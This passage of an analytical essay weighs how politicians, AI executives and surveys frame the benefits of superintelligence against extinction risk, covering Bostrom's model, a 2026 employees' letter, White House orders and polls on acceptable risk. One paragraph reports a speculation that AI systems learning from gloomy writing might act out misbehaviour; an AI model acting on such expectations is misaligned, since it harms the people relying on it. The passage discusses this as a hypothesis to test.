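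The slogan uses the present death rate as its baseline and measures the benefit in lives saved among people now alive. Bostrom does the same, except that he counts years rather than lives. But the slogan depends on the assumption that a launch would succeed. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, as many as now occur in 470 days. Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the risk by one percentage point can therefore make the same accusation against anyone who hurries.

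People can accept the death toll without accepting Andreessen's conclusion. Rudolf and Florence call it a moral tragedy that more than 50 million people a year die against their will, and they want medicine to eliminate every cause of death as fast as possible. But they also think AI could plausibly cause human extinction, and they urge great caution about letting AI systems improve themselves.

### Winning the race

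Politicians in Washington talk more about China than about medical benefits. At the White House on 29 September 2026, Trump said there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan*. Two weeks earlier, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Johnson called this a threat to every American.

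Describing the benefit of superintelligence as national rank assumes that China will build the technology if the United States does not. One country can rise in rank only if another falls. This description includes only two outcomes, leading and losing, so it leaves out both an agreement and a catastrophe that kills everyone, including the winner.

Speakers often promise both cures and victory over China, although the two promises support different conclusions. A cancer drug invented in a Chinese laboratory would work just as well on an American patient, so the hope of cures is a reason to want somebody to succeed. It becomes a reason to beat China only if Americans expect China to withhold the drug or use its lead against them. Amodei explicitly makes that second step, fearing that authoritarian governments might end up with powerful AI if companies like his held back.

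### Roulette, surgery and dice

Yoshua Bengio's comparison with Russian roulette treats refusing to play as safe, though people will still die of other causes, and leaves out any benefit from success. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of death is 17 per cent, close to the mean of 18.3 per cent in the AI Impacts survey.

The abstract of Bostrom's paper compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Such a patient has a reason to take the risk and can choose when to have the operation. But the patient represents each person alive today, all of whom will die without some new treatment. Humanity as a whole continues through its children and has no known fatal condition. The analogy also assumes a trained surgeon, but nobody has performed this operation before.

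In November 2026, Amodei wrote that people have long imagined AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster, and called this "fundamentally the wrong way" to look at it. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-made AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

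He is right that nobody should treat the risk as fixed, and Bostrom's timing model doesn't. But after making every improvement it can, a developer still has to decide whether to launch with some probability of disaster remaining. Amodei believes that the right choices can make it "very small". That might mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and someone could reasonably accept only the second.

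| Description | Expected without superintelligence | Who gains | Unit | Options | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cure cancer | Patients die under today's medicine | Sick people | Years of life | Build it or lose the cure | Trials, narrower AI, a failed launch |
| AI will bring abundance | Ordinary growth | Everyone | Goods and services | Build it or stay poorer | Who owns the gains, and how little extra wealth adds for the rich |
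| Delay kills | The present death rate | People now alive | Lives | Now or later | Deaths from a failed launch |
| We must win the race | A rival gets there first | One country | Rank | Lead or lose | An agreement, or a disaster that kills both sides |
| Russian roulette | Safety | Nobody | Lives | Play or refuse | Other causes of death, and any benefit |
| Surgery on a dying patient | Everyone now alive eventually dies | People now alive | Years of life | Now, later or never | Consent, future generations, the surgeon's inexperience |

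### Promise and danger from the same people

Several of the people who promise the most from superintelligence have also given the starkest warnings. Elon Musk told a conference in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that AI had a 10 or 20 per cent chance of ending humanity, but he thought the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Few executives have stated both the risk and the benefit so plainly. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, his conclusion requires that the future with superintelligence, if humanity survives, be worth at least 1.25 times the future without it. Living 50 years instead of 40 would be a gain of that size.

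Amodei struck a similar balance in January 2026, before the year's incidents. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him warning of "real danger" and describing a rite of passage for humanity that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Describing the passage as inevitable removes the option of never launching superintelligence from the argument and leaves only the question of how to get through.

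The Hugging Face attack in July changed Altman's tone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Altman "a leading proponent of AI acceleration" and reports that he had never experienced a security breach so "viscerally". *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that he told a podcast on 28 July that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against the new capabilities. By the end of September he was telling CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". He wanted to make safety claims with enough confidence "that people don't have a bunch of anxiety".

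Amodei still promised benefits as large as before, but over the summer he changed his view of how much care they required. He began his September request for a slowdown by discussing cures. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. The story of his father's death is an argument for speed, yet he tells it shortly before asking for an extra year or two.

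Other executives changed their positions less. *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*, an Associated Press report in Mint, names Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as the main figures who played down the fear of runaway AI. After the heads of the largest companies signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, Zuckerberg posted that the agreement should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended". He presents the danger as a quality-control problem that each company can handle itself.

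These quotations come from a few prominent people and don't show how common each description is. The available counts are small. Quartz found the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times in Amodei's January essay. *Why They Disagree*, the study of public arguments about AI risk, recorded only four speakers who said that AI could carry life to other worlds. Establishing that the industry as a whole has moved from promises to warnings would require a fair sample of company statements, news reports and speeches in Congress from before and after July 2026, and a record of which baseline, beneficiaries and options each one assumed. Altman and Zuckerberg took different paths, which suggests that an average might hide considerable variation between speakers.

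### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter asking for tools to slow AI, appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The signatories begin by hoping that AI could create "a dramatically better future", but add that this is "not guaranteed". They argue that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that humanity may need to buy time "to realize AI's potential".

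Most of the slogans present a trade-off between safety and benefits. In that last phrase, safety makes the benefits possible, so a slowdown appears to have no downside. In terms of the formula, the signatories want to raise the chance of a successful launch and assume that its value stays the same. They leave out the people who would die during the delay, which is the only part of the problem that Andreessen mentions.

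The open letter from frontier lab employees is vague about both the good future and the bad one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz says he thinks this helped it attract so many signatures. Its drafters asked for preparation without asking anyone to slow down yet, wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause or a shutdown, and did not spell out the threat to human existence. People could sign without agreeing on how likely extinction is. Mowshowitz would have been more explicit, but he considers the wording masterful.

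The signatories' own comments support his view. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. But he signed because he thinks a planned response is better than a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes any new rules won't become too broad. Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, stressed the conflict of interest. He says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* that companies and countries gain by pushing "the accelerator all the way down" even when humanity would be better off if the future did not "arrive all at once".

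The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the Center for AI Safety reprints in its newsletter, calls for a ban and mentions no benefits. The employees' letter gives readers who want cures a reason to support it, whereas the Statement leaves them to work out what would be lost under a ban.

### The White House

Trump hardly changed his language after the incidents. On 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay, he blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen, and KMUW notes that he did not explain whom he meant. *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports him saying that AI would bring "more good than bad". That claim compares building AI with not building it. Even if it is true, AI could still be worth delaying if a later launch would do better.

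Trump cites both the benefits of AI and a technological race in his official decisions. In November 2025 he ordered the Energy Department to build a system that combines national laboratories' supercomputers with AI agents and large government collections of scientific data. In the order for this project, called the Genesis Mission, he describes the United States as being in a decisive technological race. He also promises discoveries that can "solve the most challenging problems of this century", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. 1news.az's *Белый дом*, a Russian-language summary of a White House fact sheet, reports that the government has committed more than $5 billion to the mission, for breakthroughs in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing. The same fact sheet presents the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which contains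 more than 90 federal measures, as a way to win the race.

The Genesis Mission is a documented case of a government funding AI in the name of cures, but it is weak evidence that the promise of cures is driving a rush to superintelligence. Emilia Javorsky, who disputes that superintelligence would cure cancer, wants more funding for AI tools that serve science directly. A project to organise scientific data for such tools is fairly close to what she recommends.

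On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their reports, websites and letters. According to the order, AI helps Americans do what was previously impossible in science and medicine, and the new name should reflect the "limitless opportunities" it creates. The order's statement of purpose, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, mentions no danger. Trump also gave a shorter explanation: "Because it's not artificial." Hindustan Times says the real aim was to improve the technology's image when Americans were worried about jobs and electricity prices. That may well be true, but it is the newspaper's interpretation, not a reason Trump gave.

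Whatever the motive, the new name makes it harder to discuss whether the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk. In the order, "super intelligence" covers everything the law already called artificial intelligence. That includes both a chatbot that helps people use government services, which Trump unveiled the same day, and any system that could outthink all of humanity. Someone who opposes building such a system can easily sound opposed to the chatbot, and people can mistake the benefits of ordinary software for benefits of superintelligence.

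Trump and the leaders of six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. The signers describe its purpose as a "positive future for the American people and the world" and commit the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes the full passages. The dangers the signers name include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats and AI that hacks into systems without instructions. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord treats safety as a way to earn customers' trust, which helps the companies by making caution and growth appear compatible. Trump also promised that day never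 to "stifle" AI.

### Do grand promises excuse a dangerous race?

Critics of the AI industry think companies use the promised benefits to justify the risks. The Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris's organisation, introduced its interview with Javorsky by asking whether companies were selling a false promise of a cancer cure "to justify a dangerous race". It mentioned that she lost a parent to cancer to show that she isn't cynical about the disease. Amodei talks about his father's death for a similar reason. Their losses show that both care about sick people, but not which of them is right about how to help.

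The Center's notes to the interview also contain several corrections. The 2011 paper behind Javorsky's figures for the growth of medical knowledge doesn't explain how they were derived. The notes also list hepatitis C and some leukaemias as counterexamples to her claim that medicine had never cured a complex chronic disease. Her main argument still holds, because it is based on trials being slow and data being poor, but the corrections show that critics' claims need checking as well as the companies'.

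Critics also charge that promises and warnings both attract money. Investors can infer an enormous market from the claim that AI will end disease, and a powerful product from the claim that it might overwhelm civilisation. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay, for all its warnings, "reads as a positioning statement". In September, Alberto found that some readers dismissed the call for a slower pace as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while others thought the call did not go nearly far enough. The White House adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were frightened, but to "stop pretending" that they were being purely altruistic, because they could face huge claims for damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

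None of these critics has shown what Amodei or Altman was thinking, and a self-interested person can still tell the truth. The two executives' sacrifices are better evidence of their motives. Altman said in September that he would put off OpenAI's sale of shares until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to KMUW. Postponing the sale would be odd if talk of danger were only a way to raise money. Anthropic delayed training its next model less than two weeks after its own shares began trading. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* suggests that the slowdown may also have hurt business. But a company of Anthropic's size could easily absorb a six-week delay, so these actions count against the most cynical reading but leave plenty of room for mixed motives.

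Amodei tends to begin with the benefits, which annoys some people who want him to go further. thezvi calls this the "most frustrating thing" about his essays, because Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but barely argues for this claim. Lifland disagrees with Amodei on that point because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Opening with cures can make a later claim about safety seem more plausible than it is, but a cure for cancer would not be evidence that people could control the system that found it.

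### Does talk of doom hide the gains?

Trump's complaint about "negative forces" is one version of the opposite charge. Rudolf and Florence make a more careful version from within AI safety, arguing that as AI has become more powerful, people have described its possible benefits less and less ambitiously. They recall that early members of the AI safety movement hoped to settle the universe, and that Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Since then, they say, those who expect extinction have concentrated on preventing it, people who work on policy have avoided sounding like science fiction, and researchers have turned to practical problems with existing models.

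That left the subject of benefits largely to "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Rudolf and Florence share their enthusiasm for growth and energy, but find their vision oddly small because it seems to stop at successful AI companies. They also find it strangely inhuman, since it celebrates the "thermodynamic will of the universe" more than the welfare of people. Finally, they accuse the accelerationists of assuming that innovation is always useful, when AI might be an exception.

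Rudolf and Florence want better descriptions of a good future, partly so that people know what they are trying to reach. They also argue that fear can bring about what people fear, as when Oedipus's father tried to have his son killed and so ensured that the two would later meet as strangers. They note that Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic writers, with getting him interested in AI. Finally, they suggest that AI systems, which learn from what people write, might pick up gloomy expectations about how AI behaves and act on them.

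The example of Altman is weaker than it looks because hopeful visions have recruited builders too, as Hassabis's ambition for DeepMind shows. On that evidence, a campaign of optimism could speed up the race at least as much as a campaign of fear. The idea about training data is more interesting because researchers could test it by training similar models on hopeful or gloomy accounts of AI and comparing how they behave. The first reason needs no such evidence, because anyone who weighs the benefits of superintelligence against its risks has to put a value on success, which is hard without some idea of what life would then be like.

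Rudolf and Florence imagine AI that files taxes and arranges parcel returns, private tutors for everyone, software that finds a compromise between two countries before they fight, and a society in which people no longer have to work. They expect life in that society to have less of the meaning that comes from hardship, but think less suffering is worth that loss. In their most ambitious scenario, medicine defeats every cause of death. They acknowledge that the technology guarantees none of this, and they worry about what would happen if machines made the important decisions or the economy no longer depended on people. Many of these benefits, including the tutors and the tax filing, need nothing close to superintelligence. Their vision would be more useful to somebody deciding how much risk to accept if it separated those benefits from the ones that require superintelligence.

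## What the public accepts and whether wording changes it

Haggstrom guessed that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of death in exchange for a very long life. A 2025 survey had already asked 933 Australians about a similar trade-off. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of them would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

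Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, helped run the survey and uses it to argue for stricter regulation. The sampling error is about three percentage points, so the true share could be slightly above or below half. Either way, the median respondent's limit is near 1 per cent, far below the limits in most of the models.

### One per cent for twenty years

Someone with 40 years left to live, or 60 if a launch goes well, gains on average from any launch with a risk below 33 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, they can expect 59.4 years on average instead of 40. The table shows how far the cutoff falls if later years count for less. A solution to climate change would raise all the calculated figures.

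| How the 20 extra years count | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 33% |
| Diminishing value, with Bostrom's gamma of 0.26 | 26% |
| Value grows with the square root of remaining life | 18% |
| Later years discounted at 3 per cent | 16% |
| Median Australian respondent | about 1% |

Charles Jones's planner would accept a risk of about 26 per cent if AI only halved the death rate and gamma were 2. Even if AI brought only faster growth, the lowest cutoff in his table is 1.9 per cent. Growiec and Prettner's cutoff of one in 100,000 is stricter than the median Australian's, but it depends on an implausibly high value of life. Their planner would also give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a growing extinction risk that never exceeds one in a million.

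Respondents may not have believed they would get the 20 extra years. Only 23 per cent of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and people who distrust the companies on safety may not believe their promises about medicine either. But doubt alone would justify refusing only if the chance of getting the extra years were below about 2 per cent.

Concern for the survival of humanity explains the refusal better. The bargain offers 19.4 extra expected years at a 1 per cent risk, so a person should refuse it if the end of humanity, on top of her own death, would be as bad for her as losing 1,940 years of her own life. She would have to care about people who would live later, or about humanity continuing at all, because her friends and children would gain from the bargain too.

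"Catastrophic risk" can also mean much less than extinction. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, from an earlier American survey, defines a "global risk" as one that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. If a catastrophe killed one person in ten, a 1 per cent risk of it would give each person a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Respondents who had that in mind when they refused were even more cautious than the table suggests. Others may have taken "1 per cent" to mean "some risk" without calculating anything.

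Noetel also reports that 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut catastrophic risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent. For the person with 40 or 60 years left, a launch today at 5 per cent risk gives her 57 expected years. A launch in ten years at 0.5 per cent risk gives her 59.75 if she survives the wait, so the delay makes sense even if she thinks only of herself.

A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Most people with 40 years left would die before it ended, and the person in the example would lose 17 expected years by waiting. If success meant 1,400 years of life, a ten-year delay would also be too long for people who count only those now alive. At today's death rate, a perfectly safe launch in ten years would give each person about 1,310 expected years, compared with 1,330 for a launch today with a 5 per cent risk of extinction.

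Many of these respondents therefore seem closer to the view that future generations count. But the question as Noetel describes it mentions only the lower risk and not the people who might die waiting for a cure. Some respondents might have answered differently if it had mentioned those deaths.

In the same survey, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight. The 0.5 per cent risk that would remain after the ten-year delay is 150,000 times higher. People who supported the delay did not necessarily accept the remaining risk, but a government could not derive a usable risk limit from the two answers together.

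### Never, or only once it is safe

The best-known American poll about superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute also organised. The poll surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before answering.

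The 64 per cent who opposed developing superhuman AI for now fall into two groups. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent said developers should wait for confirmation that it can be safe and controllable. (Transformer discloses that the Institute funds its publisher.) The second group might accept development one day, but the published result doesn't show whether they would consider a one-in-a-hundred risk safe enough or would require something closer to one in a million.

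Only 5 per cent of respondents wanted developers to go "as quickly as possible". In Hardin's announcement of the Statement, Tegmark described this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because 31 per cent chose neither the fastest option nor one of the two restrictive ones, and some of them might be content with a race.

Respondents were less opposed to expert-level AI. Seventeen per cent wanted nobody to develop it, and another 40 per cent wanted development halted until it was proven safe. On speed, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, so at least 37 per cent supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have agreed with anything that sounded cautious.

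The reasons people gave match the main arguments in the debate fairly well. The most popular reasons against advanced AI were human extinction, people becoming enfeebled or replaced, and concentrated power. The most popular reasons in favour were solving major social and scientific problems and creating abundance. Respondents who knew more about AI tended to see both the benefits and the dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards.

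Independent polls are less one-sided, but they mostly ask about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute quotes several from 2025. In April, Pew found that 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac University found the same month that 44 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 38 per cent expected more good than harm. In the same poll, 69 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In March, YouGov found that 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 29 per cent a positive one.

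Australians have become more negative about AI. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64 per cent said the potential risks outweighed the benefits, up from 52 per cent in 2024, and 34 per cent said the opposite. But in Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), a January survey of 2,010 Australians, 46 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

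Opinion probably didn't move 18 points within a few months, so much of the gap likely comes from how the two polls asked the question. Nearly everyone in the Lowy poll picked a side. If a survey lets people say that risks and benefits are about equal, fewer will pick one.

Almost two thirds of Minderoo's respondents thought AI was moving too fast, so at least one in six wanted it to slow down without believing that its risks outweighed its benefits. That position is coherent and close to what many supporters of a pause argue, but asking people only whether AI is good or bad would not reveal it.

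### Expecting extinction and worrying about something else

Around a quarter of people in recent polls take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of those voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

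A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two priorities. That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected it. About one in 17 of all voters made AI a priority, so expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on people's priorities.

Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 Australians in October 2025. A quarter said AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from a fifth in 2023. In YouGov's American poll, 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race. These figures measure different beliefs, because it is easier to be concerned that something could happen than to call it likely.

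| Survey | People | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetel | 933 Australians | 2025 | 1% risk of catastrophe for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change | half refuse |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults | September–October 2025 | When to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% once safe, 5% as fast as possible |
| Roy Morgan | 3,543 Australians | October 2025 | Whether AI creates or solves more problems | 65% creates, 35% solves |
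| Minderoo | 2,010 Australians | January 2026 | Whether risks outweigh benefits | 46% say they do |
| Lowy Institute | Australians | 2026 | Whether risks outweigh benefits | 64% say they do, 34% say the opposite |
| Jain | 3,008 American voters | May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% say it is |

People may also fear some human uses of AI more than losing control of it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate what AI might do within ten years, on scales with zero in the middle. AI that humans can no longer control received a risk score of 57, compared with 68 for misuse by criminals, 67 for supervision of people's private lives and 66 for AI that determines warfare. Participants also thought supervision of private life was much more likely than a loss of control.

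### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Critics of the focus on existential risk, including some quoted in Scientific American, say speculation about the future distracts society from discrimination, lost privacy and weaker labour rights. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then distracts from present harms.

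Each step is open to doubt. ChatGPT's success might explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, and extra investment wouldn't necessarily make people ignore discrimination. The argument is stronger about technology executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves, since that could distract from current harms. But these executives may be prominent for other reasons.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw people's attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of AI's risks. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich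 that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two, but it doesn't show what years of headlines would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also leave open what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited budgets, so work on one concern could still reduce work on the other, even if public worry doesn't shift.

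### Which warnings make people want to act

A message can worry people without persuading them to do anything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

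Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It ranked worst or second-worst for most groups, and reached only fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but the test doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

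This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message with a low score may still have an effect, even though people found the others more compelling. One badly received message can also lower the average for a whole theme. The mental health average fell sharply because of a line about an AI therapist who made a user doubt what was real. The test didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed, whether the change lasted or whether anyone later signed a petition. Several of its organisers want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to find out what works but also a stake in the result.

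All six themes were harms, so the test can't show how a warning about extinction would compare with the promise of a cure or the claim that China will build superintelligence first. Those comparisons matter most for the slogans companies and politicians use.

The low score for existential risk is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's poll, where extinction was among the leading reasons not to develop advanced AI. People can consider extinction a strong reason for caution and still be more likely to write to a politician about their children. The same pattern appears in The Argument's poll, where some voters expected extinction but ranked other issues higher.

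### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence. If people's opinions followed these interests, older and poorer people would be keener on AI than everyone else.

In the Roy Morgan survey, people aged 65 and over were the most sceptical age group, with 68 per cent saying that AI creates more problems than it solves, compared with 65 per cent of all Australians. The Lowy Institute says that the shift against AI was uniform across age, education and income. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31 per cent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Optimism was concentrated among men and richer people, while women and people on lower incomes were more worried.

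None of these surveys compares healthy people with sick ones, so they can't test that part of the claim. Emma Pierson would wait longer for a cure despite her high risk of breast cancer, but she is only one person.

These survey results don't refute Bostrom, because he is describing what would be good for people, which may differ from what they say they want. He thinks many people turn down extra years because they picture old age as it is now. An 85-year-old who dislikes chatbots might still gain more than anyone from a treatment that made her young again, but the surveys were about AI in general, not such a treatment.

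But people can disagree with Bostrom's calculation without being wrong about their own interests. A poor person might expect the rich to get the treatments first, and may well be right. Trippenbach and colleagues think people who feel the economic and political system has failed them see AI as part of that system. In the five-country survey, respondents described technological change as something that happens to them.

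Older people may also care more about their families than about extra years for themselves. In the message test, people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs. Bostrom assumes that such concerns within families roughly cancel out. The test doesn't measure whether they do, but its result is a reason to doubt that older people would choose a launch date mainly for their own benefit.

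### How far the answers can guide policy

The 1 per cent figure from the Australian survey is a poor basis for a risk limit on superintelligence. People were answering a question about a technology that doesn't exist, with nothing at stake, and small probabilities are hard to think about. If half would also have refused a risk of one in a thousand, a government could learn little from the 1 per cent figure about where the limit lies.

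Supporters of an early launch can't assume that the public would accept a 19 per cent risk when half of those asked refused a 1 per cent risk. Supporters of a permanent ban can't claim that most Americans agree with them, since 70 per cent of the Institute's respondents didn't choose "never". Polls from different sponsors in two countries found support for going slowly, so that support probably doesn't depend on one loaded question.

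Better wording would help surveys measure what the public accepts. Some people agree with almost any statement, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) partly allows for this by asking people whether they support government regulation that slows AI and whether they oppose it. Strongly agreeing with both statements gives a middle score on that pair. The same study combines attitudes to smarter-than-human AI, large data centres and sentient machines into one score for banning advanced AI. The combined score is less useful for this question, because someone could want to ban sentient robots and still welcome a superintelligence that cures disease.

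A more useful survey would randomly assign people different versions of the same gamble. Some would face a risk of 0.1 per cent and others 1 or 10 per cent, in return for 20 years of life or several centuries. Some would read that 62 million people die each year, and others that China will launch first if their country waits. If a tenfold change in the risk hardly altered the answers, pollsters would know that people weren't responding to the number. Asking the same people again six months later would show whether the wording had any lasting effect.

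Companies could easily pay for a survey on what level of risk the public accepts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one leading developer a score of zero for how it decides what risk to tolerate. The reviewers found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.
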